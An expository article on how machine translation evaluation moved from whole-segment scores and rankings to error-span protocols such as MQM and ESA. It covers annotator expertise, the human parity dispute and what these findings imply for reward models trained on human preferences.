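# Error-span evaluation in machine translation and what it teaches about fine-grained feedback for language models

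## Why translation evaluation moved from single scores to marked errors

Machine translation evaluation measures how well a computer program has translated a text. For most of the field's history, evaluators graded each translated sentence as a whole or chose between two translations of it. Since 2021, the organisers of the leading evaluations have increasingly asked annotators to mark error spans, the exact stretches of text that are wrong, and to grade the severity of each error. Developers of large language models also rely on human verdicts about whole texts to test and train their models, so the reasons translation researchers grew dissatisfied with such verdicts have some relevance outside translation.

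### Why translations are hard to grade

Most sentences have many acceptable translations, and Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) note in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that the full set is usually unknown. Evaluators therefore commonly compare a machine's output with a reference, a human translation of the same source text. BLEU, a widely used automatic metric, counts how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference, so a good translation that uses different words scores badly. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, mention an attempt to avoid this problem by encoding all the correct translations of a sentence in a compact network, which took up to two hours per sentence.

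Two competent human judges can rank the same two translations in opposite orders without misreading anything, for example when one translation sounds natural but is slightly inaccurate and the other is exact but clumsy.

Noise in the scores also matters less for ranking whole systems than for judging a single segment. A segment is the unit that annotators judge, usually a sentence and in recent tests a paragraph or more. To rank systems, organisers average the judgements of many segments, and much of the noise cancels out. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, observed that even workers who click at random hardly disturb a system ranking, because they cannot favour one system consistently. The noise in a judgement of a single segment doesn't cancel out this way. Averaging more scores also doesn't correct a blind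 spot that all the annotators share.

### Scales, rankings and the slider

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly shared tasks in which research groups translate the same texts and the organisers rank the results. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reports an early round, in which participants graded translations on two five-point scales. Adequacy measured how much of the meaning had survived, and fluency measured how well the text read in the target language. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) reports a larger study a year later, in which more than 100 judges gave over 81,000 judgements in 330 hours, or a little under fifteen seconds per judgement.

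The judges did not agree much. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means full agreement. Graham and colleagues report a kappa of 0.31 for adequacy at WMT 2007. When annotators instead ranked several translations of the same sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed, kappa was 0.37. Ranking was the official WMT method from 2008 to 2016.

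The advantage did not last. Kappa for ranking was 0.40 in 2011, 0.26 in 2013 and 0.37 in 2014, and annotators who judged the same item twice agreed with themselves only moderately (0.41 to 0.58 over those years). Ranking also discards information, since it records which translation an annotator preferred but not whether the difference was a comma or a missing clause. The number of judgements needed for reliable results probably grows with the square of the number of competing systems. Most of the annotators were also researchers with their own entries in the contest, and they slightly favoured those entries even though the annotation was blind.

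Direct assessment (DA), the official WMT protocol from 2017, was the response to this disagreement. Its designers suspected that the rating scale caused part of it. A judge who places a sentence between "non-native English" and "good English" has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. A slider lets the judge choose a point in between. In their 2013 experiment, Graham and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judge fluency on a five-point scale or on a slider, then sorted the slider scores into five bins to compare the two.

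Workers agreed with their own earlier scores slightly less on the raw slider (a kappa of 0.496) than on the five-point scale (0.505). The statistical filtering that continuous scores allow did help. Among workers who passed a reliability test, self-agreement rose to 0.647, though only 13% of workers passed. After filtering and standardising, agreement between different people on five categories barely rose, from 0.160 on the plain five-point scale to 0.169. With only two categories, roughly "good" and "bad", it rose from 0.331 to 0.475. So the evidence for DA mostly showed that one can find people who are consistent with themselves.

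In the full protocol, the annotator sees one translation at a time, next to the reference, and moves an unnumbered slider to show agreement with a statement such as "The black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text." The slider's position corresponds to a score from 0 to 100. Each batch of 100 items contains 70 system outputs and 30 controls: ten references, ten exact repeats, and ten outputs that the organisers deliberately damaged, for instance by deleting four words from a sentence of nine to fifteen. A worker counts as reliable if their scores drop significantly more for the damaged outputs than they differ between exact repeats. Workers who met this standard produced 35% of the adequacy batches that Graham and colleagues collected for Spanish to English.

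The organisers then standardise the scores, because some people grade harshly and some use only a corner of the scale. From each raw score x they subtract that annotator's mean μ and divide by that annotator's standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

If a lenient annotator averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and a harsh one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, an 85 from the first and a 70 from the second both become z = 1. A system's score is the average of its z-scores. With this method, the designers reproduced the 2012 WMT rankings for translation between Spanish and English and found a larger number of significant differences between systems than the original evaluation had. They spent about US$40 per system for each direction and each quality judged.

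Workers in this scheme don't have to agree with an expert. That makes it cheap, but it also means that a worker who reliably notices four missing words passes the test even if they consistently miss subtle mistranslations. This hardly mattered while systems made gross errors.

### The human parity dispute

The imprecision of single scores began to matter in 2018, when Hassan, Aue and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores people gave to the machine's translations and those they gave to human translations of the same test set. Under that definition, parity is easier to achieve when the scoring method is less sensitive to differences in quality.

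Their evaluation was careful by the standards of the day. Bilingual crowd workers compared each translation with the Chinese source, so a bad reference translation could not affect the scores, and three annotators scored every item. The best system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 assessments per system. Those figures pool three rounds on one sample of sentences. On three further samples, the human translation scored higher than the machine each time, by up to about two points, but the difference was never statistically significant.

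Two groups replied within months, using the data Microsoft had released. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the problem was showing annotators isolated sentences. They hired professional translators with at least three years' experience, four to judge adequacy and four to judge fluency, and had them choose between the human and machine versions. Each translator judged some single sentences in random order and some complete news articles, all originally written in Chinese.

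| What the translators judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When professionals judged adequacy one sentence at a time, they showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations (p = 0.244), which reproduced Microsoft's result. When they saw the whole article, they preferred the human translation (p < 0.05). Some errors cannot be seen in a single sentence. In an article about an app, for example, the human translator wrote "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used three different names, "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

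*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) examined the test set. Half of its "Chinese" sentences had been translated from English for WMT. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which would make the machine's task easier. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked the human translation, Microsoft's output and Google's for 503 sentences, shown in their original order with the neighbouring source sentences visible. TrueSkill, a statistical model, converted their 6,675 pairwise judgements into scores. For sentences originally in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher than Microsoft's output (1.939 to 1.199). For sentences originally in English, Microsoft's output was nominally ahead (1.059 to 0.772), but the difference was not significant.

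The evaluators' expertise also affected the results. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the professionals separated human from machine translations by about 1.05 points, compared with 0.38 for the researchers, and the professionals agreed with each other more often (kappa 0.254 against 0.130).

Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own scores for the originally Chinese sentences alone and found the result most awkward for the parity claim: the human translation was significantly better (p < 0.05). The crowd workers' scores had captured the difference, but the mixed test set had hidden it, so it is hard to blame DA for everything. The replies also relied on few people and one language pair, and they changed several things at once. Still, WMT adopted document context and texts originally written in the source language in 2019, and a Czech system that had outscored the human translation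 in 2018 then scored significantly below it.

The two groups then worked together on a follow-up, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which identified specific errors, as neither scores nor rankings can. A bilingual co-author classified the errors in translations of 150 sentences without knowing who or what had produced them. The machine output had at least one error in 118 sentences, compared with 81 in Microsoft's human translation. The machine made word-order errors in 17 sentences and the human translator in one. A second human translation, which had been heavily edited for fluency, had errors in 103 sentences. Professional translators had already ranked it below the first for adequacy, and the error counts showed why. Some of the meaning was missing from 62 of its sentences, compared with 22 in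 the first. The two human translations were about equal on most other kinds of error.

Error counts from one annotator are weak evidence because they depend heavily on who does the counting. Hassan and colleagues had examined 500 sentences from the same system using similar error categories and found incorrect words in under 8% of them. The follow-up's annotator found them in 85 of 150, or 57%. The later annotator could see the surrounding document and the samples differed, but a sevenfold gap suggests that the two analyses counted different things as errors.

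### A shared vocabulary of errors

Commercial translation agencies had been counting errors for years. From the late 1990s, many used the LISA QA Model, a trade association's list of 25 error types, or SAE J2450, a list of seven for car service manuals. Both graded errors by severity, since misspelling "receive" matters less than dropping a "not" from a critical instruction. Agencies altered the lists to suit their clients, so the same translation might score 99% under one version and 93% under another.

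Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) grew out of an unfinished revision of the LISA model. Two EU-funded projects, QTLaunchPad and QT21, developed it between 2012 and 2018. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014) describe a hierarchy of 114 issue types under headings such as accuracy and fluency. An evaluator is meant to pick only the types that matter for the job. Because all evaluators draw on the same vocabulary, their results remain comparable where their selections overlap.

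*Using a New Analytic Measure for the Annotation and Analysis* (Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues, 2014) reported the first published MQM results on machine translation. Nine translation companies marked error spans in nearly acceptable translations, in four language directions. Developers could see from the marks that statistical systems were the most likely to leave content out, and that rule-based systems more often chose the wrong function words, such as articles and prepositions. Agreement between annotators was only modest, with word-level kappa averaging 0.30, about the same as for earlier WMT rankings.

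Freitag and colleagues later stated the underlying idea most directly: any score or ranking of translations implicitly rests on identifying errors and other imperfections. An annotator who drags a slider to 70 has presumably noticed something wrong but doesn't record what it was. If the annotator marks the errors instead, researchers can later compute several scores from them, with different weights for different uses. However, two translations without errors get the same score, even if every reader would prefer one of them.

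### Reward models, preferences and rank correlation

A reward model scores outputs so that developers can train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. For a language model, it typically takes a user's request and a response and returns one number. An optimisation algorithm then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training therefore relies on scores for individual responses, where noise does not average out as it does in a system ranking, and can amplify any systematic mistake in those scores.

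Developers commonly train reward models on pairwise preferences. An annotator reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A standard method assumes that the probability of choosing response A over response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward 2 higher for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

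A preference label is therefore similar to the rankings that WMT collected from 2008 to 2016, and like a DA score it doesn't record what was wrong. If an annotator rejects a 400-word answer because of one false date, the label applies to all 400 words, and the reward model can learn that the date was the problem only from many other comparisons. An annotator who misses the false date may well prefer the answer that contains it. The parallel with translation is loose because an open-ended answer often has no source text against which every phrase can be checked.

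Researchers need some way to tell whether a reward model or a translation metric is any good, and the usual test is how far its ordering matches a human one. Kendall's tau is a simple measure of this. Take every pair of items, count the pairs that both orderings put the same way round (C) and the pairs they put opposite ways round (D), and, if there are no ties, compute

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

If human judges rank three translation systems A, B, C from best to worst, and a metric ranks them A, C, B, the two orderings agree that A beats B and that A beats C, but disagree about B and C. Tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical orderings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. Tau doesn't depend on the size of the differences between systems, so misordering two nearly equal systems lowers it as much as misordering a good system and a bad one.

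The calculation also treats the human ranking as correct. If B and C were really the other way round, the metric in the example would have been right on every pair and would still score 0.33. Something like this had been happening at WMT. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the 2020 entries, and most automatic metrics matched the resulting ranking better than WMT's own human scores did.

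## Marking errors and turning them into a score

When annotators mark errors instead of grading whole segments, they need rules for what counts as an error and a way to turn the marks into a score. Most recent work starts from the rules that Freitag and colleagues wrote for their MQM annotation of the 2020 WMT entries. Error Span Annotation (ESA), a lighter protocol, has since replaced MQM for most human evaluation at WMT. ESA annotators still mark errors, but they don't categorize them, and they give the overall score themselves.

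### The MQM procedure

Freitag and colleagues took ten translations, some by humans, of 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 segments from Chinese to English. Three professional translators, from a pool of six per language pair, annotated each segment without knowing which system had produced each translation.

Annotators see the source and translation side by side within the whole document and read the segments in order. In borderline cases, they judge a phrase by whether it fits the document, not by how it reads on its own. They can go back and change earlier marks.

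For each error, the annotator highlights the wrong words, then chooses a category and a severity. The instructions call for small spans, so two mistranslated words in a sentence count as two errors. If the same stretch of text has several errors, the annotator records only the most severe. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the five worst if there are more. This limits the penalty a long segment can receive.

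Freitag and colleagues trimmed the MQM hierarchy to five main headings:

| Heading | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency, character encoding |
| Terminology | Inappropriate for context, inconsistent use |
| Style | Awkward |
| Locale convention | Format of addresses, currency, dates, names, telephone numbers and times |

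An "other" category covers any remaining errors, and a "source error" category covers mistakes in the original text, which don't count against the translation. A "non-translation" category, added after a pilot run, is for segments so garbled or so unrelated to the source that picking out individual errors would be pointless. It applies to the whole segment, and annotators can't mark any other errors there.

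Annotators choose an error's severity separately from its category. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it appears in a visible or important part of the text. A reader would notice a minor error but wouldn't be misled by it. Annotators can also record a neutral remark, such as a preference for a different word, without lowering the translation's score.

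Many versions of MQM have a fourth level, critical, for errors that do disproportionate harm in a particular application. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because that harm depends on what the text is for, and their test set had no single use. They expected annotators to find it easier to tell real errors from imperfections than to tell major errors from critical ones.

The instructions are deliberately short and leave much to the translators' judgement. For example, they don't specify whether "1 inch" should become "1 Zoll" or "2.54 cm" in German.

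### Weights and the scoring formula

Each mark carries a penalty:

| Severity | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | Everything else | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | Everything else | 1 |
| Neutral | Any | 0 |

The score that one annotator's marks give a segment is therefore

score = 5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors, except punctuation) + 0.1 × (minor punctuation errors)

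or 25 for a non-translation. Lower is better, and because of the five-error limit the range runs from 0 to 25. The segment's score is the average over its annotators, and a system's score is the average over its segments.

The MQM standard suggests weights of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. Freitag and colleagues fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10. For each setting they resampled the data to check how stable the system ranking was, and a weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. This is a sensible test for comparing systems, but it doesn't measure whether readers find one major error as bad as five minor ones.

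Minor punctuation errors get a low weight for a different reason. The wrong style of quotation mark or a stray space changes how a text looks but not what it means, and a simple program can fix it. Punctuation that does change the meaning, such as the missing comma in "Let's eat grandma", still counts as a major error and gets a weight of 5.

### A worked example

Suppose a German medicine leaflet contains the sentence "Nehmen Sie höchstens zwei Lutschtabletten pro Tag und lassen Sie sie langsam im Mund zergehen". In English this is "Take at most two lozenges a day and let them dissolve slowly in your mouth." System A produces:

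"Take at least two lozenges per day , and let they dissolve slow in the mouth."

System B produces:

"Take at most two Lutschtabletten a day and let them dissolving slowly in mouth."

An annotator might mark them like this:

| System | Marked span | Category | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | at least | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| A | they | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
| A | slow | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
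| A | space before the comma | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| B | Lutschtabletten | Untranslated text | Major | 5 |
| B | dissolving | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
| B | in mouth | Grammar | Minor | 1 |

System A scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1, and system B scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.0, but A's translation is far more dangerous for a patient. B's sentence gives the right dose, and readers can see that a word is still in German and ask a pharmacist what it means. A's sentence is easy to understand but would lead the patient to take too many lozenges. The critical level exists for errors like this one. If "at least" were marked critical, the standard's weights would give it ten times the penalty of the untranslated word.

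Averaging over annotators can further obscure how serious an error is. If one of three annotators overlooks "at least", that person's marks for A add up to 2.1, and the average falls from 7.1 to 5.4, even though the sentence is no safer.

### What the total leaves out

The length of a span does not affect the score. Freitag and colleagues thought it would add little once the category and severity were known, so one wrong word and one wrong clause both get a penalty of 5. The number of spans does affect the score, and it can depend on incidental details of grammar. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I've entered the burrata dimension", which a system translated with the German verb for entering data into a computer. The right verb also needs a different auxiliary elsewhere in the sentence, so the annotator marked two spans for one mistake.

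Longer segments receive larger penalties even when their quality is the same. Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating a text with two major errors doubles its penalty from 10 to 20. This was tolerable when segments were single sentences, but WMT has moved to paragraphs and whole documents. The five-error limit reduces this effect, but it gives a paragraph with ten major errors the same score as one with five. Under the limit, a segment with only minor errors also can't receive a penalty above 5, even if it is tiresome to read.

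Severity also depends on judgement, and annotators using the same definitions can label very different proportions of errors as major. In the 2020 data, annotators called 12% of errors major in translations from English to German and 47% in translations from Chinese to English. For omissions alone, the figures were 13% and 61%. Chinese to English is the harder task, so some of this gap is probably real. But different people annotated the two language pairs, so we can't tell from the data how much of the gap comes from stricter annotators. The same score therefore doesn't mean the same thing for both language pairs.

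The choice matters because major errors dominate the total. For Chinese to English, the points from minor errors ranged only from 0.74 to 0.82 across the ten translations, while the points from major errors ranged from 2.71 to 5.08. The MQM score there was close to five times the number of major errors.

Omissions are hard to mark because the translation has no wrong words to highlight. Freitag and colleagues had annotators highlight the missing content in the source text, which records what the translator left out. ESA annotators instead mark a "[MISSING]" tag attached to the translation, so that the protocol also works when the source is a recording or a video and there is no source text to highlight. The tag shows that something is missing but not what. That is enough to lower a score, but it is much less useful for training a model on the marks, because a method that penalises the wrong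 words has none to penalise.

### Error Span Annotation

Kocmi and colleagues designed ESA to keep the marking and drop the parts of MQM that need specially trained annotators. It has two steps:

1. The annotator highlights every error in the translation and sets each one to minor or major. The highlight only needs to cover the rough area of the error, and each error gets its own highlight.
2. With those highlights still visible, the annotator sets a slider from 0 to 100 for the whole segment. Labels describe four points: at 0 no meaning survives, at 33 some of it does, at 66 most of it does with few grammar mistakes, and at 100 both meaning and grammar are perfect.

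A system's official score is the average of the slider scores. The error marks don't count towards it directly, but are there to make the annotator look for errors before giving a number and to record what the annotator found. Scoring with a slider avoids the length problem, since the slider stops at 0 however long the text is, and it lets an annotator count a mistake that appears in two places only once. In one of the paper's examples, a system translated a gardener's list of collards, kale and chard as the German words for cabbages, kale and lard, and the annotator gave the sentence a score of 17.

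To validate the protocol, Kocmi and colleagues used the English to German texts from WMT 2023, which already had MQM annotations. They took 207 segments from each of 12 machine translation systems and one human reference. Eight bilingual annotators did a first round of ESA and ten translators did a second. Ten MQM specialists annotated the same material again with MQM. The researchers used the existing WMT annotations as the standard for comparing everything else.

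| | ESA | New MQM annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per segment | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Hourly pay | Standard translator's wage | Double |
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in the original MQM | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Segment-level correlation with the original MQM (Kendall's tau) | 0.227 and 0.250 | 0.189 |

The times are averages of each annotator's median. Pooling all the annotators gives 29 seconds for ESA and 38 for MQM, a somewhat smaller saving. After accounting for the difference in pay, an ESA segment cost roughly a third as much as an MQM segment. Both protocols put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the original MQM annotators had. Direct assessment, which WMT had used on the same texts with similar labels on the slider, did noticeably worse. It placed the human reference in the second group of systems, while the original MQM annotators had put it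 clearly first.

The ranking was less accurate when Kocmi and colleagues computed ESA scores from the marks instead of using the slider. So ESA's good result depends on the annotator's overall judgement.

This is decent evidence that ESA can rank systems cheaply, at least for one well-resourced language pair. It is weaker evidence that ESA finds errors as well as MQM does, because the new MQM round was a poor standard for comparison. Its annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 in the original WMT annotation of the same translations. The first ESA round marked 0.45 and the second 1.00. Marks from one ESA round covered only 29% of the original errors, and the new MQM marks covered 32%. Nearly everything the ESA annotators marked (93%) was also in the original set, so they missed many errors but weren't inventing them.

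The quality checks support the same conclusion. The researchers damaged some translations by replacing a few words with nonsense, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the intact one in 86% of cases, and MQM annotators in 78%. But only 56% of the ESA annotators' responses included a mark on the nonsense itself, compared with 76% for MQM, a difference that the MQM annotators' greater experience may partly explain. Some ESA annotators evidently noticed the problem and lowered the score without marking the error. This is harmless for ranking systems, but it leaves a serious gap in a dataset meant to teach a model where errors are.

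ESA provides a second check on the weight of a major error, because every annotator both marks errors and gives an overall score. Kocmi and colleagues looked for the weight that made the total computed from the marks follow the annotator's own score most closely. The best fit counted one major error as 4.8 minor errors, close to the 5 that Freitag and colleagues had chosen for different reasons.

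The marks and the score still carry different information. In the 2023 data, the number of major errors in a segment correlated at −0.52 with its slider score, and the number of minor errors at only −0.20. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.69 between the number of marked spans and the ESA score in the WMT 2025 data. Even this strong correlation accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores.

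### What WMT uses now

ESA is now the default. At WMT 2025, people evaluated translations in half of the 30 language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional annotators used ESA for all of these pairs except two, which were evaluated with MQM.

For 2026 the organisers switched to a contrastive version of ESA, in which the annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, expected this to help because an error in one translation draws attention to the same error in another, and the annotator reads the source only once. They also replaced the continuous slider with steps of 5 points and tied the labels to how much work a translation needs. For instance, a score from 65 to 80 means light proofreading would be enough,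 and a score from 25 to 40 means the translation needs a major rewrite.

They tested the format on English to Japanese translations from WMT 2025. Annotators who saw three translations at once took 53.7 seconds per segment on average, compared with 77.8 seconds when they saw one at a time under the same new guidelines. Part of this saving came from marking fewer errors (1.5 per segment instead of 1.9), so the time per marked error fell by only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. A translation scored about half a point lower when annotators saw it beside a stronger one, which is small compared with most of the differences between systems. The organisers can spread this effect evenly by choosing at random which translations appear together.

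Under the guidelines for contrastive ESA, annotators mark error spans, rate each as minor or major, and give an overall score, but they do not categorize the errors. Kanojia and colleagues used the ESA scores from the 2026 evaluation to rank 38 systems across 16 language pairs.

In a related task, research groups build programs that find the errors automatically. The WMT26 (2026) rules require only the position and severity of each error. Programs may add a category, but it doesn't count towards the result. Omissions have their own field, which can be set to none, minor or major, so a program can't report two separate omissions in the same translation.

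The organisers also turn each program's marks into a quality score, starting from 100 and subtracting 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of 0. A major error now equals four minor ones instead of five. Span length affects the score only when a single major error covers the whole segment, which gives a score of 0. This rule serves the same purpose as the old non-translation category.

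### When categories are worth the cost

Error categories seem to add little to the ranking of systems when annotators also give an overall score. Even in the 2020 MQM data, Freitag and colleagues got almost the same ranking when they counted only accuracy errors, or only major errors, as when they counted all errors. In the 2023 validation of ESA, annotators who used no categories ranked the systems as well as those who did.

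Categories matter more when someone computes the score from the marks, because they show which errors hardly matter. Minor punctuation errors made up about a fifth of all errors in the English to German data. The best machine system there, from Tohoku University and partners, made far more of them than its closest rivals. Its official score of 2.02 beat OPPO's 2.25. If minor punctuation errors had cost 1 point instead of 0.1, the Tohoku system's score would have risen to about 2.6 and OPPO's only to about 2.4, putting OPPO ahead.

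The conversion in the WMT 2026 task has this weakness. It doesn't use categories, so the stray space in the lozenge example counts as a full minor error. System A would score 100 − 10 − 7.5 = 82.5 and system B would score 85, so the gap between them would grow from a tenth of a minor error to a whole one. ESA's human scores don't have this problem, because an annotator can mark a stray space without moving the slider. A reward for a language model based only on marked errors would need either categories or a severity level for trivial errors. Otherwise the model could gain as much from tidying its quotation marks as from fixing a badly chosen word.

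Error categories are most useful to developers who want to know what to fix. The 2020 annotations showed that the Tohoku system was outstanding in accuracy and average in fluency, while eTranslation was the reverse. The English to German systems lost about four times as many points to mistranslation as the human translators did. The humans did worse than the machines in one category, addition, perhaps because they added words to make the text read better.

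Splitting errors into accuracy and fluency may already capture much of the benefit of finer categories. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue that the full MQM list, with roughly 200 subcategories, overwhelms annotators, and that some of its categories overlap while common problems have no category. The shorter list that Freitag and colleagues used avoids some of these problems. Popov and colleagues propose a still shorter list of ten categories, four for errors of meaning and six for errors of form. Annotators grade each error from 1 to 5, then give the segment separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

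Thirteen professional translators used this protocol to evaluate English-to-Russian translations by seven systems and one human. When the researchers converted the marks into an MQM score, the human translation came third. When they averaged the two overall scores instead, it came first (83.94 to 83.87). They conclude that the best systems may have overtaken the human translator in accuracy while still trailing in fluency, a difference that would not show in a single score. Annotators also made use of the finer severity scale, placing 27% of errors at the middle level, between minor and major.

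All this took the translators a median of 6.3 minutes per segment. Less specialised annotators using ESA on the same translations took 2.5 minutes. The new protocol sorted the eight translations into seven statistically distinct groups, compared with six for ESA. That is a small gain for a process that takes two and a half times as long, and it may come from the translators' better qualifications.

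Categories are also less informative when annotators apply them inconsistently. One of the six English to German annotators in 2020 used the "awkward" label heavily and another barely used it, so a system's apparent style problem could depend partly on who had annotated its output. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs categories can get them more cheaply by collecting error marks without categories and classifying them afterwards. A developer could then pay a specialist to classify a few hundred errors from one system and leave the rest of the dataset as it is.

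## Choosing annotators: crowd workers, translators and trained experts

Annotators can only mark the errors they notice. ESA was designed to let organisers rank systems without hiring people trained in MQM, and DA had earlier relied on crowd workers who did not need to know the source language. The early evidence for crowd workers was weaker than it looked because, as Läubli and colleagues point out, researchers had compared them with developers of translation systems, who usually aren't professional translators either. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues made a much better comparison by having several groups of raters judge the same WMT 2020 translations.

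### Four evaluations of the same translations

The WMT organisers had already collected scores for the 2020 entries. Freitag and colleagues added their MQM annotation and two sets of plain scores for the same ten translations of each segment. One set came from crowd workers and the other from professional translators who were not MQM annotators. Both groups scored each translated segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). All of these raters were native speakers of the target language and could read the whole document.

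| Evaluation | Raters, English to German | Raters, Chinese to English | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, 0 to 100 | 100 researchers and translators | 115 crowd workers | 0.47 and 0.86 |
| Crowd, 0 to 6 | 276 crowd workers | 70 crowd workers | 1 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 6 translators | 6 translators | 3 |
| Professionals, MQM | 6 translators | 6 translators | 3 |

The WMT averages are below 1 because the organisers collected ratings for only some of each system's documents and discarded ratings from people who failed quality checks.

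Humans produced three of the German translations. Two were ordinary reference translations, and for the third, linguists had rewritten an existing reference as heavily as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. This third translation is correct but doesn't follow the English closely, so it is harder to check phrase by phrase.

The table shows where each group of raters ranked some of the translations. WMT had no score for one of the two human translations from Chinese, so its ranking for that language has nine places instead of ten.

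| Translation | WMT raters | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German: human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German: human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German: Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| English: human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| English: THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| English: DiDi (machine) | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

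Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation under both protocols. But the WMT raters ranked the German paraphrase and the human translation from Chinese each last in its language pair.

Kendall's tau compares full rankings by counting the pairs that two rankings put in the same order. Ten translations make 45 pairs. For English to German, the WMT raters agreed with the MQM annotators on 29 of them, the crowd on 41, and the professionals using the plain scale on 44. For Chinese to English, the WMT raters agreed with MQM on 18 of 36 pairs, the number expected by chance. The crowd agreed with it on 27 of 45 and the professionals on 44, with one tie.

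### How much of this was expertise?

The cleanest comparison is between the crowd and the professionals who used the 0 to 6 scale, because both groups rated the same segments on it. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave one, but extra ratings reduce random variation without systematically raising or lowering the average. The crowd gave the weakest German system an average of 4.85 and the professionals gave it 3.32, while both groups gave the best human translation more than 5. The crowd workers evidently missed or forgave many errors that the professionals penalised.

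Random scatter is also unlikely to explain the crowd's preference for THUNLP over the human translation from Chinese. If single ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, an average over the 2,000 Chinese to English segments would have a standard error of 1/√2000, or about 0.02, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.03. The crowd preferred THUNLP by 0.08. The real margin of error is somewhat wider, because this calculation ignores that some workers are stricter than others.

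The crowd did much better on German. The professionals' average scores for German ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, compared with 3.89 to 4.34 for Chinese to English, so the German translations differed more in quality and were easier to rank. Crowd workers seem able to rank translations when the quality clearly differs and to struggle when it is close. Toral and colleagues had found something similar in the dispute over human parity, where professionals saw a wider gap between human and machine output than researchers did.

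Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate, and that this explains the paraphrase's low rank. Crowd workers did score it just below two machine systems (5.04 against 5.11 and 5.06), whereas professionals scored it well above the best machine system (4.32 against 3.95). But the WMT raters who ranked it last were researchers and translators who worked from the English source. Their ranking may have more to do with how WMT collected the ratings. WMT collected fewer than one rating for every two segments, and the judged documents differed between systems, so a translation could rank lower because its documents were harder.

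For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference, without using the Chinese source. This method can penalise a correct translation for being worded differently from the reference, which may be why the human translation came last. Without it, the WMT raters matched the MQM order on 18 of 28 pairs, which is poor but better than chance. The WMT rankings are therefore weak evidence about crowd workers themselves.

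When professionals did the judging, the protocol made little difference to the ranking of systems. It mattered more for single segments, where the plain scale and MQM agreed with a tau of about 0.5. Ignoring ties, this means they put roughly three in four pairs in the same order. Different translators used the two protocols, so some of this disagreement comes from differences between the translators.

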